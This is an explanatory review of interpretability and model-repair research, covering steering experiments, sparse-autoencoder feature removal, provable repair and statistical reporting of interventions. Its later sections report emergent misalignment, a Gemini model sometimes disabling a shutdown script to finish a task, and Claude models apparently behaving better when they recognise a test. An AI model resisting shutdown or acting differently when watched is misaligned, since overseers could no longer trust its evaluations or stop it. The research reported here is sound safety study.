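In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the errors two language models made when screening patient messages for hazards, such as dangerous drug interactions. Of the 400 cases, 144 contained a hazard and 256 did not. The models wrote free-text recommendations, which counted as flagging a hazard if they contained a phrase such as "call 911". Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards and missed 79. Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named concepts, flagged 51.

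A probe on Qwen's internal states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model knew much more than its answers showed, and tried four methods of putting that knowledge to use:

- **Concept steering** sets 20 hazard-related concepts in Steerling to chosen values.
- **Sparse-autoencoder steering** fixes 20 hazard-related features in Qwen's layer 14 at the levels they have when the model detects a hazard.
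- **Activation patching**, as they call it, adds a direction at layer 22. The direction is the average state on detected hazards minus the average state on missed ones, so this is steering in the usual sense.
- **The truthfulness separator vector (TSV)** uses the same subtraction at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

The table shows the main result for sparse-autoencoder steering and the best reported setting for each of the others:

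| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken | Net change in hazards detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | −5 of 132 (−3.8 points) |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 144 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | +11 of 144 (+7.6 points) |
| TSV, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | +15 of 144 (+10.4 points) |

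The first row covers only the 132 hazards in physician-written cases. Basu and colleagues report a net effect of −28.8 points for this method, which is the correction rate minus the breakage rate. This isn't a change in accuracy, because the two rates apply to different numbers of cases. Still, the method did no better than suppressing random concepts, which corrected 26 missed hazards and broke 29 detections. The setting in the table, which puts each hazard concept near the top of its range on detected hazards, also did little better than switching the same concepts off. Switching them off corrected 17 missed hazards and broke 25 detections.

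The TSV raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but its effect on overall accuracy depends on the 256 benign cases. Without steering, Qwen got 216 of these right, so its accuracy was 281 out of 400, or 70.3%. If steering left every benign case unchanged, accuracy would rise by 3.75 points to 74%. Basu and colleagues don't report false alarms under steering, and 15 more would cancel the gain. Some increase in false alarms seems likely, because the vector pushes the model towards the state it is usually in when it flags a hazard. The "minus" direction in the sign-error study had the same weakness and changed correct minus signs along with wrong ones.

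The gain also hasn't passed the third part of the test. Basu and colleagues computed the TSV from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and tried five strengths. At strength 5 the TSV had a net gain of 10 while a random direction had a net loss of 6, which is some evidence that the direction matters. But neither had any net effect at strength 1, and Basu and colleagues didn't test a random direction at strength 10.

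The zeros for sparse-autoencoder steering are hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, their method rebuilds the whole residual stream at layer 14 from the autoencoder's features, and an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers by itself. Doubling the features' levels and changing random features also had no effect. An intervention that never reached the model would produce the same zeros, and Basu and colleagues report no check that rules this out.

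### Whether the model knew about the hazards

The probe's 98.2% AUROC is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Most of the hazards (132 of 144) came from the physician's invented cases, while most of the benign cases (188 of 256) came from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also reached 96.4% at the first layer tested, before the network had done much computation. The probe read the average state over the whole message, so it may have relied largely on which words appeared.

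The number of missed hazards is uncertain too, because the keyword search didn't recognise recommendations such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search showed that Qwen had flagged 105 hazards and missed 39, so in about half of the original misses, Qwen had flagged the hazard in words the first search didn't recognise. Basu and colleagues argue that this error affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But they built the steering direction from the difference between "detected" and "missed" cases, so it may partly represent wording, and in some of the 19 corrections the model may only have rephrased its advice.

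The study is therefore good evidence that these four interventions, as carried out, repaired errors poorly, but weaker evidence that the model represented the right judgement internally and did not use it in its output. If the probe remains accurate on new cases from a single source, a simpler fix, also suggested by Basu and colleagues, would be to use it as a separate alarm and send the cases it flags to a person.

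### Steering towards the answer a probe reads

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, had more success on an artificial task. Each prompt pairs people or things with actions, as in "pilot: paint" and "baker: sweep", followed by irrelevant text and a question whose answer is one of the actions. The pairs change on every trial, so the model can't answer from memory. A probe reads the answer from the model's state at the end of the question. The main repair experiment used six pairs and 256 tokens of irrelevant text.

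If the probe and the model disagree, the method pushes the state towards the probe's answer:

new state = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ × u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the state h. The vector u has length 1 and points from the average state for the model's answer towards the average state for the probe's answer. If the two agree, there is no push. The researchers trained the probe on a third of the trials, chose the layer on another third and tested on the rest, so these results are for new cases:

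| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Errors corrected with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 21% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% | 94% |
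| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). A random direction of equal size corrected only 2% to 18% of errors. The large gains came from models that started with low accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, the method corrected more than half of the errors but raised accuracy by less than a point, because it also broke some of the correct answers, which outnumbered the errors eight to one.

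The last column shows the gold-target test, in which the researchers push towards the known right answer instead of the probe's. This can't be used as a repair, because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows why the probe-based repair falls short. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right target corrected 94% of errors and the probe's target only 31%, so the main problem was that the probe often read the wrong answer. In DeepSeek-Coder, even the right target corrected only 18%, so a better probe would hardly help. Pushing the state at that layer has little influence on the answer, at least with this kind of direction. As a check, Ravulapalli and colleagues added the difference between the two answers' output weights in the last layer. This corrected at least 99% of errors in every model, so the code was working.

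Choosing the layer separately for each model seems to matter. A second implementation used a fixed site, four pairs and no irrelevant text. Steering corrected 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four small models from other families. The probe still identified the right answer on many of those models' errors, but even steering toward the right target corrected only 13% to 38%. The method therefore failed to transfer mostly because of the site, not because the probe misread the answer.

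Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use the probe, adding a reminder just before the question that repeats the pair the probe has read. On a separate set of six models, this raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 68.7%, although steering had hardly helped that model. Steering was tested on different tasks, so the two methods can't be ranked. The DeepSeek result is puzzling because the probe was right on only 14% of that model's errors in the paper's main probing experiment, and the researchers did not keep the individual trials. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94.1% of the time, the reminder lowered accuracy by 5.3 points.

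An even simpler option is to output the probe's answer directly, which is possible because the answer always comes from a known list. The paper doesn't compare steering with this option, so the experiment is better evidence that the decoded state influences the answer than that steering is the best repair.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ravulapalli and colleagues choose a target for each case, whereas the TSV pushes every case the same way. This difference should matter a great deal for benign cases, where the TSV pushes towards the wrong answer. But it can't explain why most of the missed hazards stayed uncorrected. The right answer for all 144 was to flag a hazard, so the TSV pushed them towards the right answer, as a gold target would. It corrected 24% of them, close to the 18% in DeepSeek-Coder, the worst model in the other study. A bad reading is therefore not the main explanation,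 which leaves the site, direction and strength of the intervention as possible explanations.

The TSV's strength may have been too low. Ravulapalli and colleagues added a vector half as long as the state, while the TSV's length was at most 10, regardless of the state's length. The TSV's net gain rose from 0 to 10 to 15 as its strength rose from 1 to 5 to 10, the highest strength used.

The tasks also differ. The pairing prompt contains the answer, and the model only has to retrieve one word. Triage requires a medical judgement and a recommendation of up to 300 tokens, so the effect of steering at one position has more chances to fade or to change only the wording. The triage probe may also have learned from the doctors' labels how to recognise a hazard, in which case the model had no finished judgement for steering to bring out.

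Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't rerun the triage task, and they don't claim their method would work there. Even in the pairing task, their probe did poorly when a later instruction overwrote a pair. To find the cause, one could apply stronger pushes to the triage model at several layers, on new cases, and count the false alarms as well as the corrections. If even pushes toward the right target failed at every layer, a better probe would not help.

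### Restoring a behaviour without learning why it failed

A successful repair may reveal little about the fault. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies "skills", each made of 20 learned vectors placed before the input of an unchanged language model. One skill shifts a row of digits to the left, for example, and another swaps neighbouring digits. Nearly all the skills work well alone. With two skills in one prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in every model tested. Running the model twice, with the second skill applied to the first result, raised average accuracy to between 88.2% and 100%.

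Copying an internal state from a working run into a failing one raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, but further tests didn't support the conclusion that this locates the fault. Removing the selected components' usual contribution changed nothing in any of 32 cases, and no single site worked across a model's skill pairs. Blocking the network's attention to the second skill didn't restore the first. However, this test also leaves a gap between the first skill and the digits, and an empty gap of 20 positions was enough by itself to disable 63 of 66 skills.

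Like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the copied state may help only because it carries the results of earlier computation. The researchers say they found no local mechanism sufficient to explain the failure.

They also tried to repair the combinations permanently by retraining one of the two skills. Training on eight examples of the combination reduced that skill's median accuracy on its original task to between 0.9% and 23%, depending on the model and the run. Training on the original task as well kept this accuracy between 88.9% and 99%, though it used twice as many examples.

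The repairs also transferred poorly. In one small model, with 256 examples per pair and practice on the original task, accuracy was 90.4% on the trained pairs. It was 10.4% on pairs whose first skill had been left out of the training, compared with 5.7% without any repair. Running the model twice is still the better fix for most purposes because it changes no skill and needs no new examples, although it takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long.

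### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

Repair through located components has worked better when the model errs by relying on the wrong information. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's profession only 61.9% of the time but matched their gender 87.4% of the time.

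Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. They looked at what activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. The worst group in the table is whichever of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses had the lowest accuracy:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
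|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on new cases improved substantially overall. The table doesn't track individual biographies, so some answers that were correct before may now be wrong, but no group's accuracy ended up below 76%. The classifier did not go back to relying on gender even though it was retrained on the original biased data. This is encouraging evidence that the repair lasts, although restoring the 55 features might bring the fault back.

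Training on balanced data worked about as well, so anyone who has such data doesn't need the features. The method is useful when nobody has labels that separate gender from profession, because a person can still recognise that a feature is about gender. It depends on features that people can understand. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used individual neurons because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

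*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the test with a language model, instead of people, judging which features were irrelevant. Removing those features improved a biased classifier in both the original small model and Gemma-2-2B.

### Undoing emergent misalignment

Faults in language assistants are often much broader. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the activity of 2.1 million autoencoder features before and after the bad training, steered with the 1,000 most promising and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

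The most important feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the badly trained versions. For each direction, Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This is good evidence of control in both directions, but a model repaired this way could still be a poor assistant, because up to one in ten of its answers could be incoherent.

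Ordinary fine-tuning was a better fix. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, and the one remaining case was ambiguous. The same number of steps on correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated training mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment without reversing its cause. They warn that light fine-tuning may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

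Neither fine-tuning fix required knowing about the toxic persona feature, but the feature was useful for detecting the problem. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the usual misalignment test. Misalignment first appeared on that test somewhere between 25% and 75% bad examples. A located component can therefore give early warning of a fault even when changing that component is not the best way to correct it.

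### Guaranteeing outputs over a whole region

All of these results come from samples of cases, so they don't show what happens on untested cases. Provable repair instead changes a network so that its output meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) distinguishes two versions. Point repair covers a finite list of inputs, while polytope repair covers the infinitely many inputs in regions with flat sides, such as line segments and polygons.

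For positive inputs, their example network computes

y = −max(0, wx) + max(0, x − 1), with w = 1

The requirement is that y stays between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Changing w to 0.8 achieves this:

| x | y before | y after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 2 (outside the region) | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Checking y at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough to prove the requirement for the whole region, because the graph of y is a straight line between each point and the next. If both ends of a straight line are between −0.8 and −0.4, so is everything between them. The same reasoning works in more dimensions, where one checks the corners of each piece on which the network is linear.

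In a larger network, changing a weight usually moves the points where the graph bends, which are the corners to be checked. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are active, and the repair changes only the second copy, which computes the values. The bends then stay in place, and the output at each corner depends linearly on the changes to any one layer. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the smallest change to one layer of the two-copy network that meets all the requirements, or show that no such change exists.

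A sampled test gives weaker assurance than the proof. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3% for inputs drawn the same way. The proof rules out a failing stretch of width 0.001 between 0.5 and 1.5, but if one existed, all 1,000 samples would miss it about 37% of the time, and an attacker could look for it deliberately.

However, the proof covers only the stated region. In the example, the repair also changes the output at x = 2, and nothing guarantees that the new value is acceptable. Making the smallest change to the weights should limit such side effects, but it doesn't rule them out. The region also has to include the inputs that the network gets wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing an image classifier along the line from a clear picture to a foggy one, which covers every amount of fog in between, but only for that picture.

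*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states the problem in general form. Given original weights θ₀, a set of inputs A, a set of allowed outputs B and a budget of k changes, is there a θ that differs from θ₀ in at most k weights such that

N_θ(x) is in B for every x in A?

The paper also points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result. A proof about the exact weights may not hold for the rounded ones, so developers should state whether their tool solves the repair problem for the exact weights or the rounded ones.

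### Provable repair in transformers

Polytope repair requires a piecewise-linear network, and the attention in a standard transformer is not piecewise linear. Existing guarantees for transformers are therefore much narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves properties of a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and a circuit with three connections, and it required first removing the model's normalisation and replacing some attention heads with small programs.

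In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair unmodified BERT-type transformers, which classify text rather than generate it, by changing one layer near the output. The right answer must outscore the others by a safe margin on every error in a repair set, and so must the existing answer on every example in a "remain" set. The second requirement is based on an approximation, so they check it on the repaired network. They also prove that each repaired answer stays the same under small changes to the vector entering the edited layer. This guarantee can't be restated as a set of sentences it covers, because changing one word might move the vector much further.

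These are the results for one sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, whose 108 errors came from text altered to fool it:

| Method | Errors in the repair set corrected | Ordinary text | New altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5.6% | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of the same layer | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |

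The original network gets 5.6% of the "errors" right because Hsu and colleagues selected them after short preparatory fine-tuning. They chose the ordinary test examples from the prepared network's correct answers, so accuracy on those could only fall. WARP also preserved all 800 answers in the remain set, although two fell just short of the required margin. All 908 examples in the error and remain sets therefore ended up with the intended answer, but 8.6% of the correct answers on other ordinary text became wrong. When the researchers left out the remain set, accuracy on ordinary text fell to almost zero, even though the method still aimed to correct every listed error.

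WARP is 12.3 points more accurate than LoRA on new altered text but 6.1 points less accurate on ordinary text. On these figures, WARP gives higher overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the inputs are altered. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, WARP raised DistilBERT's accuracy on new altered text from 37.4% to 44.1% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary text from 99.2% to 83.8%. For that task, the repair would reduce DistilBERT's overall accuracy unless more than about 70% of the inputs were altered.

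## Stating and judging a claim of limited scope

The sentence "WARP repairs DistilBERT" leaves out what share of the inputs must be altered text before the repair raises overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether it is true for the inputs they care about. A testable claim states the component, the intervention, the inputs, the measure and the comparison. A claim of limited scope also states the intervention's strength, the model version, the harms and the nearest untested cases.

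### Rewriting an overbroad sentence

The sign-error study by Agarwal and colleagues measured most of these things. A hasty summary of its results might be "Language models have a sign direction, and removing it corrects their sign errors." The table replaces each part of that sentence with a claim based on the results for Llama on determinants.

| Part | Overbroad sentence | Bounded claim |
|---|---|---|
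| Model version | "Language models" | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Component | "a sign direction" | The difference between the output weights for "−" and "+", at two late MLP layers |
| Intervention and strength | "removing it" | Reversing what those layers write along the direction and doubling its size (α = 3) |
| Inputs | "their sign errors" | 121 new determinant solutions, replayed up to a minus sign that should have been a plus |
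| Measure | "corrects" | The model's preferred sign changed from wrong to right in 33 cases (27%) |
| Comparison | None | A random direction of equal size flipped one of 923 wrong minus signs across all five models |
| Harms | None | The edit also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs |
| Untested | None | The accuracy of complete solutions, adding the direction, and a prompt to check every sign |

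The correct count is 33, because nine of the 42 flips went from the right sign to the wrong one. The original sentence also describes the wrong intervention, since removing the direction would be α = 1.

The claim is still short when written out: "In Llama 3.3 70B, reversing and doubling the output of two late MLP layers along the minus–plus direction corrected 27% of wrong minus signs in new determinant problems. Using a random direction instead corrected almost none. The edit also spoiled 95% of correct minus signs, and its effect on complete solutions is unknown." A developer can see from this that they shouldn't apply the edit to every minus sign.

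The claim should also include the uncertainty in the 27%, which comes from only 121 cases and is compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 36%. It should also say that this test was exploratory, whereas most of the study's tests had pass marks set in advance.

An abstract rarely has room for all eight parts, so it should keep those that would change a reader's decision. In this example, they are the model, the size of the effect and the harm to correct answers. The list of untested cases can't be complete, so it should cover what readers are likely to assume, such as that a corrected sign leads to a corrected answer.

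### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A claim can have the right scope and still say more about the cause than the experiment supports. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a norm for this, borrowed from econometrics. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for a result to support a causal claim. Under their norm, a paper should:

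1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports the causal claim, such as activation patching;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions are wrong.

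For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. A high recovery score doesn't establish any of these, and they object to papers that report one as if it did. Each assumption can be at least partly tested. A researcher can damage the circuit and see what the rest of the network still does, clamp later neurons to their natural ranges, and check the model's answers as well as its logits.

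Narrow claims need fewer assumptions. The narrow claim about Llama covers only an edit's effect on certain signs, which the experiment measured directly. The broader claim that "Llama chooses its signs along this direction" would need something like all three of the assumptions above.

### How much the audit can bear

To show that the norm is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. A single coder found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None had a test that could have falsified its assumptions, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score as causal support without discussing the assumptions this required, and three did so in part. The other two, which distinguished validation scores from causal support, were both written to criticise existing methods.

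They then extended the audit to 30 papers. Two people independently coded each paper from its title, abstract and basic publication details. The table shows how often they agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
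| Does it include a test that could falsify them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu found that either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They treat these counts as uncertain but describe as robust their finding that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions. However, the coders read only abstracts, and such a section would be in the main text, so they would have found almost none whatever the papers contained.

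The ten-paper audit covered main texts, so its count of zero is stronger evidence, but it relied on one coder and a hand-picked sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge that it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. When another coder labelled the 30 papers, agreement with the final labels on disclosure was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions recognisably. It could equally show that the coding rules were unclear, or that nobody can judge a paper's disclosures from its abstract.

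The audit is therefore decent evidence that several prominent papers don't list the assumptions behind their causal claims. It can't show how common this omission is across the field, and it is too small to rank methods, although the sparse-autoencoder papers did worse (6 of 6 used a score in place of assumptions) than the patching papers (2 of 7). As with Joshi and colleagues' study of wording, the recommendation doesn't depend on the count, because readers need to know what a causal claim assumes whether or not most papers say so. The more serious worry, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors would paste in a standard list, so reviewers would have to ask what evidence supports each assumption.

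### Calculating how far chance could have moved the result

A measured effect also depends on which cases were sampled. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, accounts for this. The researcher first declares a population of inputs, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average score over both populations, and the method calculates an interval for that average.

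The simplest case has a sample size fixed in advance. If the researcher draws n tests independently from the declared populations, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

average ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. For 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043. Suppose a researcher patches the agreement head on 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of sentences and the average recovery is 0.68. The true average for that population is then between 0.637 and 0.723 with at least 95% confidence. This holds however the scores are distributed. Cutting the margin to 0.02 would take about 4,600 tests.

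The interval applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose all the tested sentences put a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinets", but a fifth of the sentences in actual use have a different structure. The average score on that fifth could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average over all sentences in use could be as low as 0.8 × 0.637 = 0.51 or as high as 0.8 × 0.723 + 0.2 = 0.78. A million more tests of the original kind would only narrow this range to between 0.54 and 0.74. The remaining gap of 0.2 comes from the untested fifth, and reducing it requires testing those sentences or making an assumption about them.

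**Stopping early.** Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the answer looks clear. This invalidates the fixed-sample calculation. With the usual interval based on the normal distribution, a researcher who checks at ten evenly spaced points has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one 95% interval that misses the true average. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points. The nth test gets a share of

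δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these shares add up to δ. The interval is then valid whenever the researcher stops, but it is wider. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.095 instead of 0.043.

A second remedy recovers most of that loss by treating the evaluation as a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that m is wrong, at odds that would be fair if m were right. Each score multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The 95% interval consists of the values whose gamblers haven't reached £20.

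When the scores vary little, bets against wrong values of the average gain quickly, so the interval soon narrows. On the Mary-and-John task, the margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with the simpler method. Showing that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 with the simpler method. Asiaee also simulated an evaluator who checked the interval every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting interval contained the true average in 96.6% of 500 such runs.

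A researcher who notices failures may want to test more cases like them, but doing so would bias a plain average of the scores. Suppose 90% of the planned patches copy a state from a short sentence and score 1, while 10% copy one from a long sentence and score 0.5. The true average is 0.95. If the researcher raises the share of long sentences to 37%, the plain average falls to 0.815, although the model has not changed.

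Asiaee corrects this by weighting each score by its planned probability divided by its actual probability. Scores from short sentences get a weight of 0.9/0.63 and those from long ones 0.1/0.37, which brings the expected average back to 0.95. A fixed share of the tests always follows the original plan, to stop any weight from becoming too large.

The weighting makes adaptive testing valid but not necessarily faster. In a comparison with five runs per method on the digit-classifying network, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor simplification was less than 70% faithful, while adaptive sampling, which concentrated on earlier failures, needed 118. Showing that a better simplification was at least 90% faithful took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with adaptive sampling.

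**Choosing the best of many.** An interval calculated for a single head is too narrow if the researcher tested all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and reported the best. The simplest correction divides the error allowance by 144, which widens the fixed-sample margin for 1,000 tests from 0.043 to 0.066.

Choosing the right score still matters. When Asiaee swapped half of a simplified network's units on average, the simplification scored 67% if he counted matching answers and 58% if he compared probabilities, and the two intervals didn't overlap. With milder swaps, the choice of score made no detectable difference. He recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

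### Is it enough that an intervention works?

Someone who only wants an intervention to work may see no need to know why it works. Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped seeking a complete account of how networks compute. The team now starts from a practical safety goal and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal.

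Their main example of what went wrong before is their work on sparse autoencoders. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team judged autoencoders by measures such as how well they reconstructed a model's states. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

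They also advise trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never needed to intervene on its internal states. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue similarly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

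Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would still fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves note that a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could pass a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They propose continuing to look for ways the proxy could fail and testing on other kinds of data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out beforehand which conditions must hold for a result to transfer, so that they can predict failures.

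Both sides cite the poor performance of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data, and their interpretations are compatible. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training data hadn't determined which features would transfer, while Nanda and colleagues conclude that practical tests are valuable, because such a test exposed the problem.

The disagreement matters most when nobody can sample the inputs of interest. A company that wants to use steering to keep its customer-service answers in French can measure the success rate and the harm on a random sample of real conversations, and knowing the mechanism would add little. But nobody can sample the prompts that attackers will invent next year, or the states of a model that doesn't exist yet. Any prediction about those depends on an assumption about what will stay the same. Causal analysis can help state that assumption but can't ensure that it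 holds.

The position of Joshi and colleagues is less demanding than it first appears, because they also accept that different uses need different amounts of knowledge. Steering may only require finding a group of related concepts together, while editing a fact requires separating it from the rest of its group.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important discoveries rarely come from planning for a practical result, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda and colleagues say that this may be right and that some of the field should continue with open-ended work, but they claim that too many researchers currently prefer it.

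Others doubt that mechanistic interpretability is worth much investment. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of the unusual cases, where the risks often are. They also point to a series of findings that didn't hold up. In one, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset. In another, a months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model found components for one task that worked less well when the question format changed slightly.

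This is a strong argument against promising a complete explanation. It is weaker against a claim like the one about Llama, which isn't offered as an explanation of the model. The point about unusual cases still applies, because an average over ordinary inputs can hide rare failures. It applies equally to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Such patterns are directions in the sense used for steering, and claims about them need the same comparisons and count of harms.

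### What a test of a model's suspicion of being tested licenses

Nanda and colleagues' leading example of practical success comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a simple steering method, subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the 0% rate alone was not reliable evidence that the model would behave well outside tests.

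Anthropic (2026) also examined evaluation awareness in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Inhibiting the model's representations of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" on Anthropic's automated audits, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a task). The intervention had limited effects on other evaluations.

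Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case it would help with misuse more often in real use than the audits suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to test. One could measure these representations during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active as in the audits, the second explanation becomes more likely.

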